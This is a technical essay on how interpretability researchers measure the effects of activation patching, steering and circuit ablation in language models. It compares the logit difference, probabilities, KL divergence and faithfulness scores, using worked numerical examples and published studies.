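Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the logit difference closely matches how a transformer works, because the components' contributions to it roughly add up. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference in favor of "Mary", whatever the other components do. The head can't easily add a fixed 20 percentage points to the probability of "Mary", because the change depends on the starting probability.

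They acknowledge that the argument has limits. Some heads respond to how strongly the model already favours an answer, so their contributions are not fixed amounts. A patch can also raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's. They suggest computing several measures each time, which takes little computation compared with running the model. Where the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

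A more basic objection is that a large change in the logit difference may have no effect on what the model writes. In the top row of the first table, the component gets full credit for adding 2, but the model would still answer "John" 98 times out of 100. With a real vocabulary, it might not write either name.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) report both logits and probabilities for a similar reason. They studied how three openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, answer multiple-choice questions. They patched between two versions of each question that had the right answer under different letters, and also converted the residual stream at each layer into scores for every token.

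Logits help reveal components that push an answer down. If the answer already has almost no probability, a further push lowers its logit but barely changes its probability. Probabilities are also useful because they show where the answer stands against all other tokens, which determines what the model writes. They make models with different logit scales easier to compare, and they distinguish a rise in the answer's logit from a general rise across the vocabulary.

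The last reason applies to single logits but not to logit differences, because a rise shared by both logits cancels in the subtraction. Investigators can also normalise logit differences, which partly addresses the problem of comparing models. The remaining reason still applies, because the difference between two answers' logits doesn't show how those answers compare with other tokens.

Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced the usual answer letters A, B, C and D with unusual ones, such as Q, Z, R and X. In some cases, Olmo and Qwen gave high scores to A, B, C and D in the middle layers and switched to the letters in the prompt only later. An investigator who measured only the logit of "Q" minus the logit of "Z" would have seen a preference appear late, but not that the model had first favoured letters that weren't among the options.

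### When several tokens are right

The logit difference is simplest when one token is right and one is wrong. In the greater-than task, any year after 1745 is right, so 54 two-digit endings are correct. For that task, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) adds up the probabilities of the right endings and subtracts those of the wrong ones. It does the same for verbs, since both "are" and "have" can follow "The keys on the cabinet". It uses the logit difference for indirect objects and capital cities.

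Zhang and Nanda's logit version of the greater-than measure adds up the logits of the later years and subtracts those of the earlier ones. If the starting year is 1745, there are 54 later endings and 45 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every logit raises the measure by 9, although no probability changes. Averaging the logits within each group fixes this but still gives a very unlikely year as much weight as a likely one. The logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' total probabilities avoids both problems, and with one token in each group it equals the ordinary logit difference.

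*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses an average of this kind. Its models express confidence in one of ten classes, such as "Highly likely", and it measures the logit of the original class minus the mean logit of the other nine. It also reports how often an intervention changes the first token, which is closer to what a user would notice.

KL divergence avoids the problem because it needs no list of right answers, but for the same reason it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) also report numerical trouble with it in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Its formula contains a ratio of probabilities, so the result can become infinite if a computer rounds a tiny probability to zero.

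### What happens when gradients replace patches

Patching one place at a time is slow. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small alone, and testing each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching, the technique that gave *Attribution Patching* its title, estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · (slope of the measure with respect to a)

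Here a is the activation, and the slope, or gradient, is how fast the measure changes with a. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients in training, can estimate the effect of every patch. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold when patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

The estimate assumes that the measure keeps changing at its initial rate for the whole length of the patch, so a measure that is flat at the starting point gives a misleading result. For a right answer with probability p, the slopes with respect to its own logit are:

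| Measure | Slope | At p = 1% | At p = 50% | At p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference or single logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log probability | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Accuracy has no useful slope at all, because it is flat everywhere except at the point where it jumps.

Suppose that only two answers are possible and a patch moves the logit difference from −6 to +6. The right answer's probability rises by more than 99 percentage points. A linear estimate multiplies the probability's initial slope, about 0.0025, by the change of 12, which gives a rise of only 3 points. Judged by that estimate, the most important component in the model could look negligible. For the final step from logits to output, the same method applied to the logit difference gives exactly 12.

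With log probability, the estimate depends on which run the investigator uses to calculate the slope. In the corrupted run, the right answer is usually unlikely, so the slope is close to 1 and the estimate is accurate at first. In the clean run, the answer may have a probability of 99%, which makes the slope 0.01. A patch that lowers the answer's logit by 6 would then reduce the log probability by about 1.6, but the estimated reduction is 0.06.

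KL divergence from the clean run fails completely at that point. Its slope with respect to any token's logit is the token's current probability minus its probability in the clean run, so every slope is zero in the clean run itself. Corrupting a component might reduce the logit difference from 3 to 1 and produce a KL divergence of 0.17, but the estimated divergence would be 0, as it would for every other component. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out this problem in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and use task-specific measures, such as the logit difference.

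Hanna and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in several proportions, then average the slopes at each blend. The slope of KL divergence is no longer zero away from the clean prompt. Five blends were enough in their experiments, so the method still takes far less compute than patching every connection. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives another reason to use KL divergence this way, which is that researchers often judge the finished circuit by KL divergence too.

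Using the logit difference avoids the curve in the final softmax, but the estimates can still be inaccurate because attention, MLPs and normalisation inside the model are also non-linear. Syed and colleagues compared estimates with actual patches on the docstring task and found a weak match, with an R² of 0.27 (1 would be a perfect linear fit). The estimates were typically about twice the true effect. Even so, they recovered known circuits better overall than ACDC, a slower method that uses actual patches. According to *AtP* (2024), the estimates can miss important components when attention is saturated, so that its slope is close to zero, or when large positive and negative effects cancel. In preliminary trials for *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors in balancing parentheses, gradient estimates did not yield circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour reasonably well.

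### Has the older advice held?

Zhang and Nanda tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters, and most of their evidence comes from GPT-2. Part of their case applies to models of any size, because a probability of 0.03 can never fall by more than 0.03. The newer comparisons only partly show how often such limits change the conclusions about a large model.

The most relevant comparison is in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how steering vectors make models refuse requests. Steering could affect much more of the model's output than the two chosen tokens, so the researchers checked their logit difference against what they call directional KL divergence. This is the patched output's distance from the corrupted run minus its distance from the clean run. The two measures gave similar results, and the researchers kept the logit difference as their main measure.

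A short calculation shows why they should often agree. Write p_i for a token's probability in the clean run, c_i for its probability in the corrupted run and z_i for its logit in the patched run. Expanding both divergences and cancelling the softmax total gives

directional KL = constant + Σ (p_i − c_i) z_i

This is a weighted sum of logits. If the only difference between the clean and corrupted runs is that some probability moves from "John" to "Mary", the sum is proportional to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the probabilities of many other tokens change too, the two measures can disagree. Ordinary KL divergence from the corrupted run gives a high score to any patch that moves the output away from that run, even if it doesn't move the output towards the clean one.

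*Weight Patching* (2026) compares measures in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. On one instruction-following task, KL divergence and a measure based on an internal vector picked out nearly the same heads and neurons. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of measure, but the comparison doesn't test logit difference against probability.

Most current studies follow the advice to prefer the logit difference, but many no longer rely on it alone. For Qwen3-4B, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference along with the separate log probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers, so readers can see which of the two changed. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) instead checks whether the right token outranks a fixed list of alternatives, and adds KL divergence because accuracy alone can't show that a circuit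 reproduces the model's full output.

*Test, then Route* (2026) combines a normalised logit difference with a count of how often a patch flips the model's answer between A and B. A flip counts only if A and B together keep at least 30% of the probability, so that a patch that wrecks the output is not counted as changing the answer. Because this is a hard cutoff, a patch that flips the answer but leaves A and B with 29% is not counted either.

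## How a logit difference can move without a better answer

A patch can raise the logit difference without bringing the model closer to the right answer. It may only make the foil less likely, or damage the model until it no longer prefers either answer. It may also shrink all the logits, or work through a part of the model that normally plays no role in the task. Investigators can check for each of these, but none of the checks is conclusive.

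### When only the wrong answer moves

Suppose that in the corrupted run "Mary" has a logit of 10, "John" has 14 and "the" has 13, and that these three words share all the probability. One patch raises the logit of "Mary" by 4, and another lowers the logit of "John" by 4.

| | Logit difference | "Mary" | "John" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | −4 | 1.3% | 72% | 27% |
| "Mary" raised by 4 | 0 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
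| "John" lowered by 4 | 0 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 91% |

If the clean run has a difference of +4, both patches close half the gap. But the first makes "Mary" a likely continuation, while the second makes the model write "the" nine times out of ten. In a yes-or-no experiment, a patch like the second would make the model begin its reply with "That" or "I" instead of "No".

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately, and suggest that raising one answer and lowering its competitors probably involve different mechanisms. But an unchanged logit for "Mary" means little unless we know how the other logits changed, and log probabilities mix the two effects. The second patch leaves the logit for "Mary" unchanged, yet the log probability of "Mary" rises by 1.2 because lowering the logit for "John" frees up probability.

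Subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary from each logit mostly avoids both problems. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so lowering one token's logit by 4 changes the average by less than 0.0001.

Looking at the two logits separately shows which one changed, but not why. A working mechanism may lower the logit for "John", since GPT-2 small has heads that stop other heads from copying the repeated name. The logit may also fall because the patch has broken something.

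### Damage that looks like repair

Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch simply destroys the model's preference. The difference becomes 0, and the normalised patching effect is

(0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.5

The patch appears to restore half the behaviour but has restored none of it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a particular risk when patching into a corrupted run. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so indiscriminate damage lowers that answer's probability most.

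The undeserved credit depends on where zero lies between the two runs:

| Clean run | Corrupted run | Effect of a patch that destroys the preference |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | −4 | 0.5 |
| +2 | −6 | 0.75 |
| +6 | −2 | 0.25 |
| +4 | 0 | 0 |

Such a patch therefore scores zero when the corrupted prompt leaves the model with no preference. In the first row, even a patch that does only part of the damage raises the score. If it removes a quarter of the preference, the logit difference moves from −4 to −3, which is an eighth of the gap.

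Heimersheim and Nanda list the logit difference as prone to this kind of false positive, and list probability, log probability and accuracy as safe. They are right if the damage spreads the probability over the whole vocabulary, because "Mary" would then get about 0.002%. But a patch might erase only the information about which name is which, and the model would still predict one of the two names. The other three measures would then be unsafe too, because the probability of "Mary" would rise from 1.8% to 50% and the answer might flip on about half the prompts.

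A better check is to try prompts where the preference starts on the other side. Suppose a steering vector moves the yes-no preference from −4 to −1 on questions that the model tends to answer "No". The vector could have pushed the preference by 3 towards "Yes", or it could have destroyed three quarters of the preference. On questions where the preference starts at +4, a push of 3 would move it to +7, while losing three quarters would move it to +1.

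An intervention can do both at once. A simple way to separate them is to write

preference after = k × preference before + b

Here k is the share of the original preference that survives, and b is the push towards "Yes". If −4 becomes 0 and +4 stays at +4, then half the preference has survived (k = 0.5) and the vector has added a push of 2 (b = 2). Drift towards zero under steering is one of the issues in the dispute over injected thoughts.

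A straight line always fits two starting points exactly, so testing the formula requires prompts with a range of starting preferences. Even then, the questions a model answers "yes" differ in content from those it answers "no", and a vector might really affect the two groups differently.

In activation patching, swapping the names in both prompts doesn't provide this check, because the corrupted run starts on the wrong side in both versions and a destructive patch scores 0.5 each time. A more useful test is to patch into a clean run from a different sentence whose right answer is also "Mary". The difference should stay near +4 if the activation carries the answer and fall towards 0 if the patch is destructive.

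Investigators can also compare the intervention with a random one of equal size, as Gao and Gao did in their steering experiment. If the chosen vector moves the preference from −4 to 0 and random vectors of the same length move it to −2, up to half the effect may be damage. But random vectors may be too weak a control. In GPT-2 small, where the residual stream has 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given direction, so it may disturb the directions the model relies on less than a real activation of the same length would. A vector taken from unrelated prompts is a stricter control.

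*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* uses another kind of control. The researchers replaced the residual stream at two token positions with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which partly disrupted the model's reports of its confidence. The same replacement one token after the first of these positions had no effect, so replacing the stream with an average does not disrupt the reports at every position. The control is weaker evidence about what the two important positions contain, because the model may hardly use the control position.

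### When every difference shrinks at once

Anything that increases ρ, the size of the residual stream before the final normalisation, shrinks the yes-no preference, even if it adds nothing in favour of either answer.

Suppose an investigator adds a steering vector just before the final normalisation. The vector is as long as the residual stream and at right angles both to it and to the direction from "No" to "Yes". The stream becomes √2 times as long, so normalisation shrinks a preference of −4 to −2.8. That would count as closing 15% of the gap to +4, although the vector doesn't point towards "Yes".

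Some neurons, the individual units of an MLP, work in much the same way. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is low when the model is confident. In GPT-2 small's last layer, these neurons have unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. The unembedding matrix turns the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no influence on them. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions, which makes the stream longer, and the normalisation then scales the logits down.

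To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) changed. They then repeated the test while holding the normalisation's scale at its original value. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it greatly reduced the effect for six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size.

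When a passage repeats, GPT-2 small's predictions become very confident, and one entropy neuron partly offsets this by becoming more active. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Entropy neurons rarely change which token is most likely, because dividing all logit differences by the same positive number doesn't change the tokens' order. Rescaling alone therefore cannot turn a preference for "No" into one for "Yes".

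In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) confirmed the mechanism by replacing the normalisation in GPT-2 models with a fixed scaling and briefly retraining the models. Replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages increased the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

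They also measured the error in direct logit attribution from treating ρ as fixed. In GPT-2 small, they compared each head's estimated contribution to the right token's logit with the change in that logit when they removed the head's output from the final stream. The average error was 49% of the average effect, with a wide confidence interval of 30% to 66%. Without normalisation, the error was zero. Contributions that add up exactly within one run therefore don't show what would happen if a component were absent. Estimates from attribution patching did not improve, so their errors probably come mostly from other parts of the model.

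Later studies raise doubts about how to find these neurons and how much they explain. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, so searching for large weights would miss them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. But it searched only the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, so it may have missed some if the entropy neurons in its models also have smaller output weights.

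One check is to recalculate the patched logit difference with the old value of ρ. In the steering example, this gives −4 again, so the whole change came from rescaling. Another check is to look at an unrelated pair of tokens, such as "Paris" and "Rome". If their logit difference has also shrunk by 29%, rescaling is the likely cause.

Holding the final scale fixed does not affect earlier normalisation steps, which can also rescale the inputs to later components. It also can't cleanly attribute a larger ρ to individual components, because ρ depends on how their outputs combine. And if the question is how confident the model is, rescaling is part of what we want to measure.

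Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which this check would miss. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If such a neuron adds half of that logarithm and "Yes" is twice as common as "No", the yes-no preference rises by 0.35, whatever the question. Comparing questions whose right answer is "Yes" with questions whose right answer is "No" can reveal this shift, because it is the same in both groups.

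### A patch through an unused route

Patching a whole component replaces everything it computes. To find out more precisely where a piece of information lies, investigators can patch a subspace instead, often a single direction. They replace the activation's value along that direction and leave the rest alone. If v is a vector of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

patched activation = a_B + ((a_A − a_B) · v) v

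Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input, x. Its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus the third.

The third unit carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it is always 0 but would affect the output if something changed it.

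Now patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units:

1. The hidden units are (5, 0, 5) for input 5 and (1, 0, 1) for input 1.
2. Along the chosen direction, the two runs differ only because the first unit differs.
3. The patch spreads this difference equally over the first two units and adds (2, 2, 0).
4. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

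The output is the same as if the input were 5, although the patch never changed the unit that carries the signal. Replacing the first two units completely, instead of patching one direction in the space they span, gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the effect disappears.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They paired texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with versions that begin "Then, John and Mary". Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use it to copy the other name. If a patch transfers this signal from one text to the other, the model should prefer "John" to "Mary".

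They looked for this signal in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. They searched for a direction using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended. They then tested the direction on sentences with new names, objects and places.

Both sentences have the same right answer, so there is no gap between a clean and a corrupted run to divide by. The researchers used the fractional logit difference decrease instead:

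FLDD = 1 − LD_patched / LD_unpatched

The measure is 0% if nothing changes, 100% if the model gives both names equal logits, and above 100% if it gives the wrong name the higher logit. They also counted how often the patch flipped the answer.

| What they patched | FLDD | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
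| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

An FLDD of 46.7% would reduce a logit difference of 3.5 to about 1.9, lowering the odds in favor of the right name from 33:1 to about 6:1. This is a large change, but the model would still prefer the right name. Makelov and colleagues argue that the change matters anyway, because three components with effects of this size would flip the answer.

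Damage could produce any FLDD up to 100%, so the FLDD alone doesn't show that the patch transferred the signal. The MLP's output is better evidence. Before the patch, it differed only slightly between the two types of sentence along the direction that the name-copying heads respond to. Afterwards, the difference was large and had the opposite sign.

The rest of the table suggests that the MLP doesn't normally carry this signal. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, and removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

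### The published reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and regard the effects as facts about how networks represent information. They reproduced the main result, with about 4% of answers flipped in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so the dispute is about how to interpret it.

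Their main objection is that removing the disconnected part can make a real signal look false. In the toy network, the third unit carries the signal, so its direction is (0, 0, 1). The part of this direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector from input 5 into input 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20% of the full effect.

This figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of 0.45. Stretching it back to length 1 removes the loss of effect, because the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues note that the original code stretches such vectors this way, but they claim that this would make the loss even larger. The misleading direction would also pass the test, because its connected part points the same way, so we can't use the toy network to tell whether the test separates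 real signals from false ones.

The broader objection is still reasonable, because nothing prevents the earlier parts of a model from writing to directions that later parts ignore. A real signal can therefore have a large disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream shows that a real signal can also pass the test, but the comparison is inexact. Makelov and colleagues treated any part of that direction that three particular heads ignore as disconnected, even though other components might use it.

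Wu and colleagues also criticise the FLDD. In their example, the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest, so the FLDD is about 50% although the probabilities have barely changed. The arithmetic is correct, but the example starts from a logit difference of 0.02, while the average in the experiment was above 3. Their stronger objection is that only 4% of answers flipped, which they regard as a failure to find anything, compared with about 85% in their own work on another model. A researcher who required a high share of flipped answers would not have claimed to find the signal in this MLP.

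Requiring the answer to flip doesn't always help. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that flipped answers, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect, and so did patching a direction without its disconnected part. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so the fitting may only have found a direction that produces the other answer. Testing the directions on facts not used to find them would help settle this.

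Comparing a direction with the whole component is the more convincing check here because it doesn't depend on how one defines the disconnected part. The MLP could still contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely. When they ran the search on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output, they found a direction with an even larger effect. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the search can succeed without any learned signal.

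## Scoring a circuit by the logit difference it keeps

Investigators use patching and ablation to find components that seem to matter, which together make up a proposed circuit. To test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, they disable the rest of the model and measure how much of the logit difference remains. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness.

### The faithfulness ratio

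In its simplest form, the score is

faithfulness = LD_circuit / LD_full

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the indirect object task this way. The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, each at particular token positions, or 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They mean-ablated all attention-head output outside the circuit, using averages over sentences about unrelated people, and did not ablate the MLPs. The full model's mean logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87%. The odds favoring the right name fell from about 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1.

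Averages over unrelated names carry no information about who got the drink, so a model with all its heads disabled should have a logit difference near 0. This changes if the investigator instead patches in activations from a prompt with the opposite answer. Disabling everything might then give −3. A circuit that brings the model back to 0 has covered half the distance to +3, but the simple ratio gives it no credit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure from the fully disabled model instead:

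faithfulness = (LD_circuit − LD_empty) / (LD_full − LD_empty)

This is the normalised patching effect, applied to many components at once.

*A Implies B* (2024) also applies the test to larger models, to study how Mistral and Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters solve small logic puzzles. Two versions of a puzzle have questions about different variables, so their proofs start with different letters, and the logit difference is between those two letters.

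### Components that push the other way

A circuit can score 100% by coincidence, without fully explaining the model's behavior. Suppose a model has three components, A, B and N. A and B each add 3 to the logit difference, and N subtracts 3.

| Components left active | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and N (the full model) | 3 | 100% |
| A | 3 | 100% |
| A and B | 6 | 200% |
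| A and N | 0 | 0% |

A alone gets a perfect score of 100%, although it leaves out two equally strong components. Adding B makes the circuit more complete and raises the score to 200%.

Like N, two heads in GPT-2 small work against the right answer, according to patching. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong. They also tested a simpler circuit without these heads or the backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of the circuit they proposed was 0.46 away. If faithfulness were the only criterion, the simpler circuit would be better, even though it omits heads known to affect the answer.

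Mechanistic Validity's online guide to these scores, *D02 — Logit Diff Recovery*, sensibly treats a score above 110% as a sign that the circuit is missing negative components. But it also treats a score between 95% and 105% as a full explanation of the model's preference, and component A would pass that test. Heimersheim and Nanda call judging a circuit when there are negative components an unsolved problem.

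### Errors that cancel between prompts

Averaging over prompts can produce the same coincidence. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 1 on the first and 5 on the second. Both averages are 3, so the circuit scores 100%. But the model's odds are about 20 to 1 on both prompts, while the circuit's are about 3 to 1 on the first and 148 to 1 on the second.

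Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the indirect object circuit separately on each prompt. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this large can arise when the full model has almost no preference. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 20,000%.

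The score also depends on whether you divide the averages or average the ratios. If the model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two prompts and the circuit has 2 and 4, dividing the averages gives 100%, while averaging the two ratios, 200% and 80%, gives 140%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. When Miller and colleagues averaged the ratios instead, they got substantially higher scores for the same circuit. Dividing the averages is safer because a single prompt with a tiny denominator can't dominate the result, but it hides how much the ratio varies between prompts.

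Some of the spread depends on the wording. The circuit scored higher when the sentence named the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") than when it named the giver second ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave"). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, each with 5% of the model's connections. A circuit found on giver-second prompts scored −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on giver-first ones. A circuit found on giver-first prompts scored −0.25 on giver-second prompts and 0.12 on giver-first ones. All four scores are poor, but the gap is about the same for both circuits, so it probably has more to do with the prompts used for scoring than with those used to find the circuit.

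### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads that normally copy the right name into the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. An investigator who didn't know about these backups would conclude that the three main heads hardly matter.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in whole layers. When they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Wang and colleagues had suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so would encourage it to develop backups. But McGrath and colleagues also saw the effect in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

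Compensation is usually partial. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the Hydra study found that backups make up for about 70% of the loss. If a component contributes 2 to a logit difference of 3, removing it should leave 1. If a backup then adds 1.4, removing the component leaves 2.4, so it seems to contribute only 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an effect of this size is usually still visible. But compensation can distort a ranking of components, because one that contributes 1 and has no backup would now look more important.

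Backups also create a problem for faithfulness. The test disables everything outside the circuit, including any backups that the investigator missed, so a circuit can get full marks without them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each sub-circuit on its own is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete. They therefore remove the same set of components, K, from both the circuit and the full model, and compare what is left:

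incompleteness = |LD_circuit without K − LD_model without K|

If the proposed circuit is the first sub-circuit and K contains all of it, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model can still use the second sub-circuit. The difference is therefore large, which shows that the proposed circuit omits the second sub-circuit.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only try a sample. Their circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads with the same function. The simpler circuit did much worse, although it had ranked higher on faithfulness. But when the researchers built the removed set K one component at a time to make the result as bad as possible, their circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's preference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). The simpler circuit did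 about as badly on this test.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a score for the damage done by removing only the circuit. The score is 1 if this does as much damage as patching all the components under study. If patching them all would bring the preference to zero, the three name-copying heads would score only about 0.05.

Neither test detects the mistake in the example with A, B and N, because the contributions there are additive. Removing A from the full model leaves 3 − 3 = 0, so A gets a perfect removal score. Removing A from both the circuit and the model leaves 0 in each, so the incompleteness is 0. The investigator has to add components to the circuit to find the mistake. Adding B moves the logit difference from 3 to 6, whereas adding a component to a complete circuit should change little.

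### Distances instead of ratios

An investigator can also measure the distance between circuit and model on each prompt before averaging, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. This distance can be the absolute difference between the two logit differences or the KL divergence between the two outputs. The table applies both measures to the examples so far, for a model whose logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts. The KL divergences assume only two answers are possible.

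| Circuit's logit differences | Faithfulness | Mean absolute difference | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (A alone) | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 6 (A and B) | 200% | 3 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 5 | 100% | 2 | 0.11 |

Both measures detect the cancelling errors and the doubled preference, but neither detects that A alone is incomplete. KL divergence might detect this in a real model if B and N also affected other tokens, or if their effects cancelled on some prompts but not others.

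*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the ACDC method, searches for circuits with a low KL divergence from the full model. It reports that this target was the simplest and most robust across its tasks, although it worked less well on the docstring task. On the indirect object task, ACDC could recover heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit without including any others.

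However, KL divergence also counts changes unrelated to the task. In the earlier example, "Mary" had 49% of the probability and a head added 2 to the logits of both names. If a circuit differed from the full model only in this way, the KL divergence would be 0.43, about four times that of the circuit that doubled the preference. To reduce it, the investigator would have to include components that affect whether a name comes next at all. Including them is right if the aim is to explain the model's whole output, but it adds clutter if the question is how the model distinguishes Mary from John.

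The absolute difference does not depend on these other tokens, but it has no natural scale. An average error of 0.5 is small if the model's preference is 6 but large if the preference is 0.7, so readers need both numbers.

### The benchmark's two scores

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used faithfulness for two purposes. Some want to find the components that help a model do a task. Others want to reproduce the model's behaviour, including the effects of components that make it worse at the task. *MIB* has a separate score for each aim.

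Both scores rate a method for finding circuits rather than a single circuit. The method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark uses that ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, ranging from the top 0.1% of connections to all of them. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best.

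For the model with components A, B and N, the scores depend on the order in which the method adds them:

| Order | Faithfulness with 0, 1, 2 and 3 components | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, N | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| A, N, B | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| N, A, B | 0, −1, 0, 1 | −0.17 | 1.17 |

The perfect score for A alone now counts for much less, because the curve moves away from 1 as soon as another component is added. CPR is best for the first order, which adds the negative component last. CMD is the same for the first two orders.

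The third order illustrates an objection from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). A method that correctly identifies N as a strong component and adds it early gets lower faithfulness and a worse CMD. In the example, a good CMD requires adding positive and negative components in roughly the right balance at every circuit size. This differs somewhat from how Mueller and colleagues present CMD, as the score that favours finding strong components of either sign.

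*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores from a public competition based on the benchmark. The table shows the indirect object results for a version of the gradient method EAP-IG.

| Model | CPR | CMD | CMD of random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1.63 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
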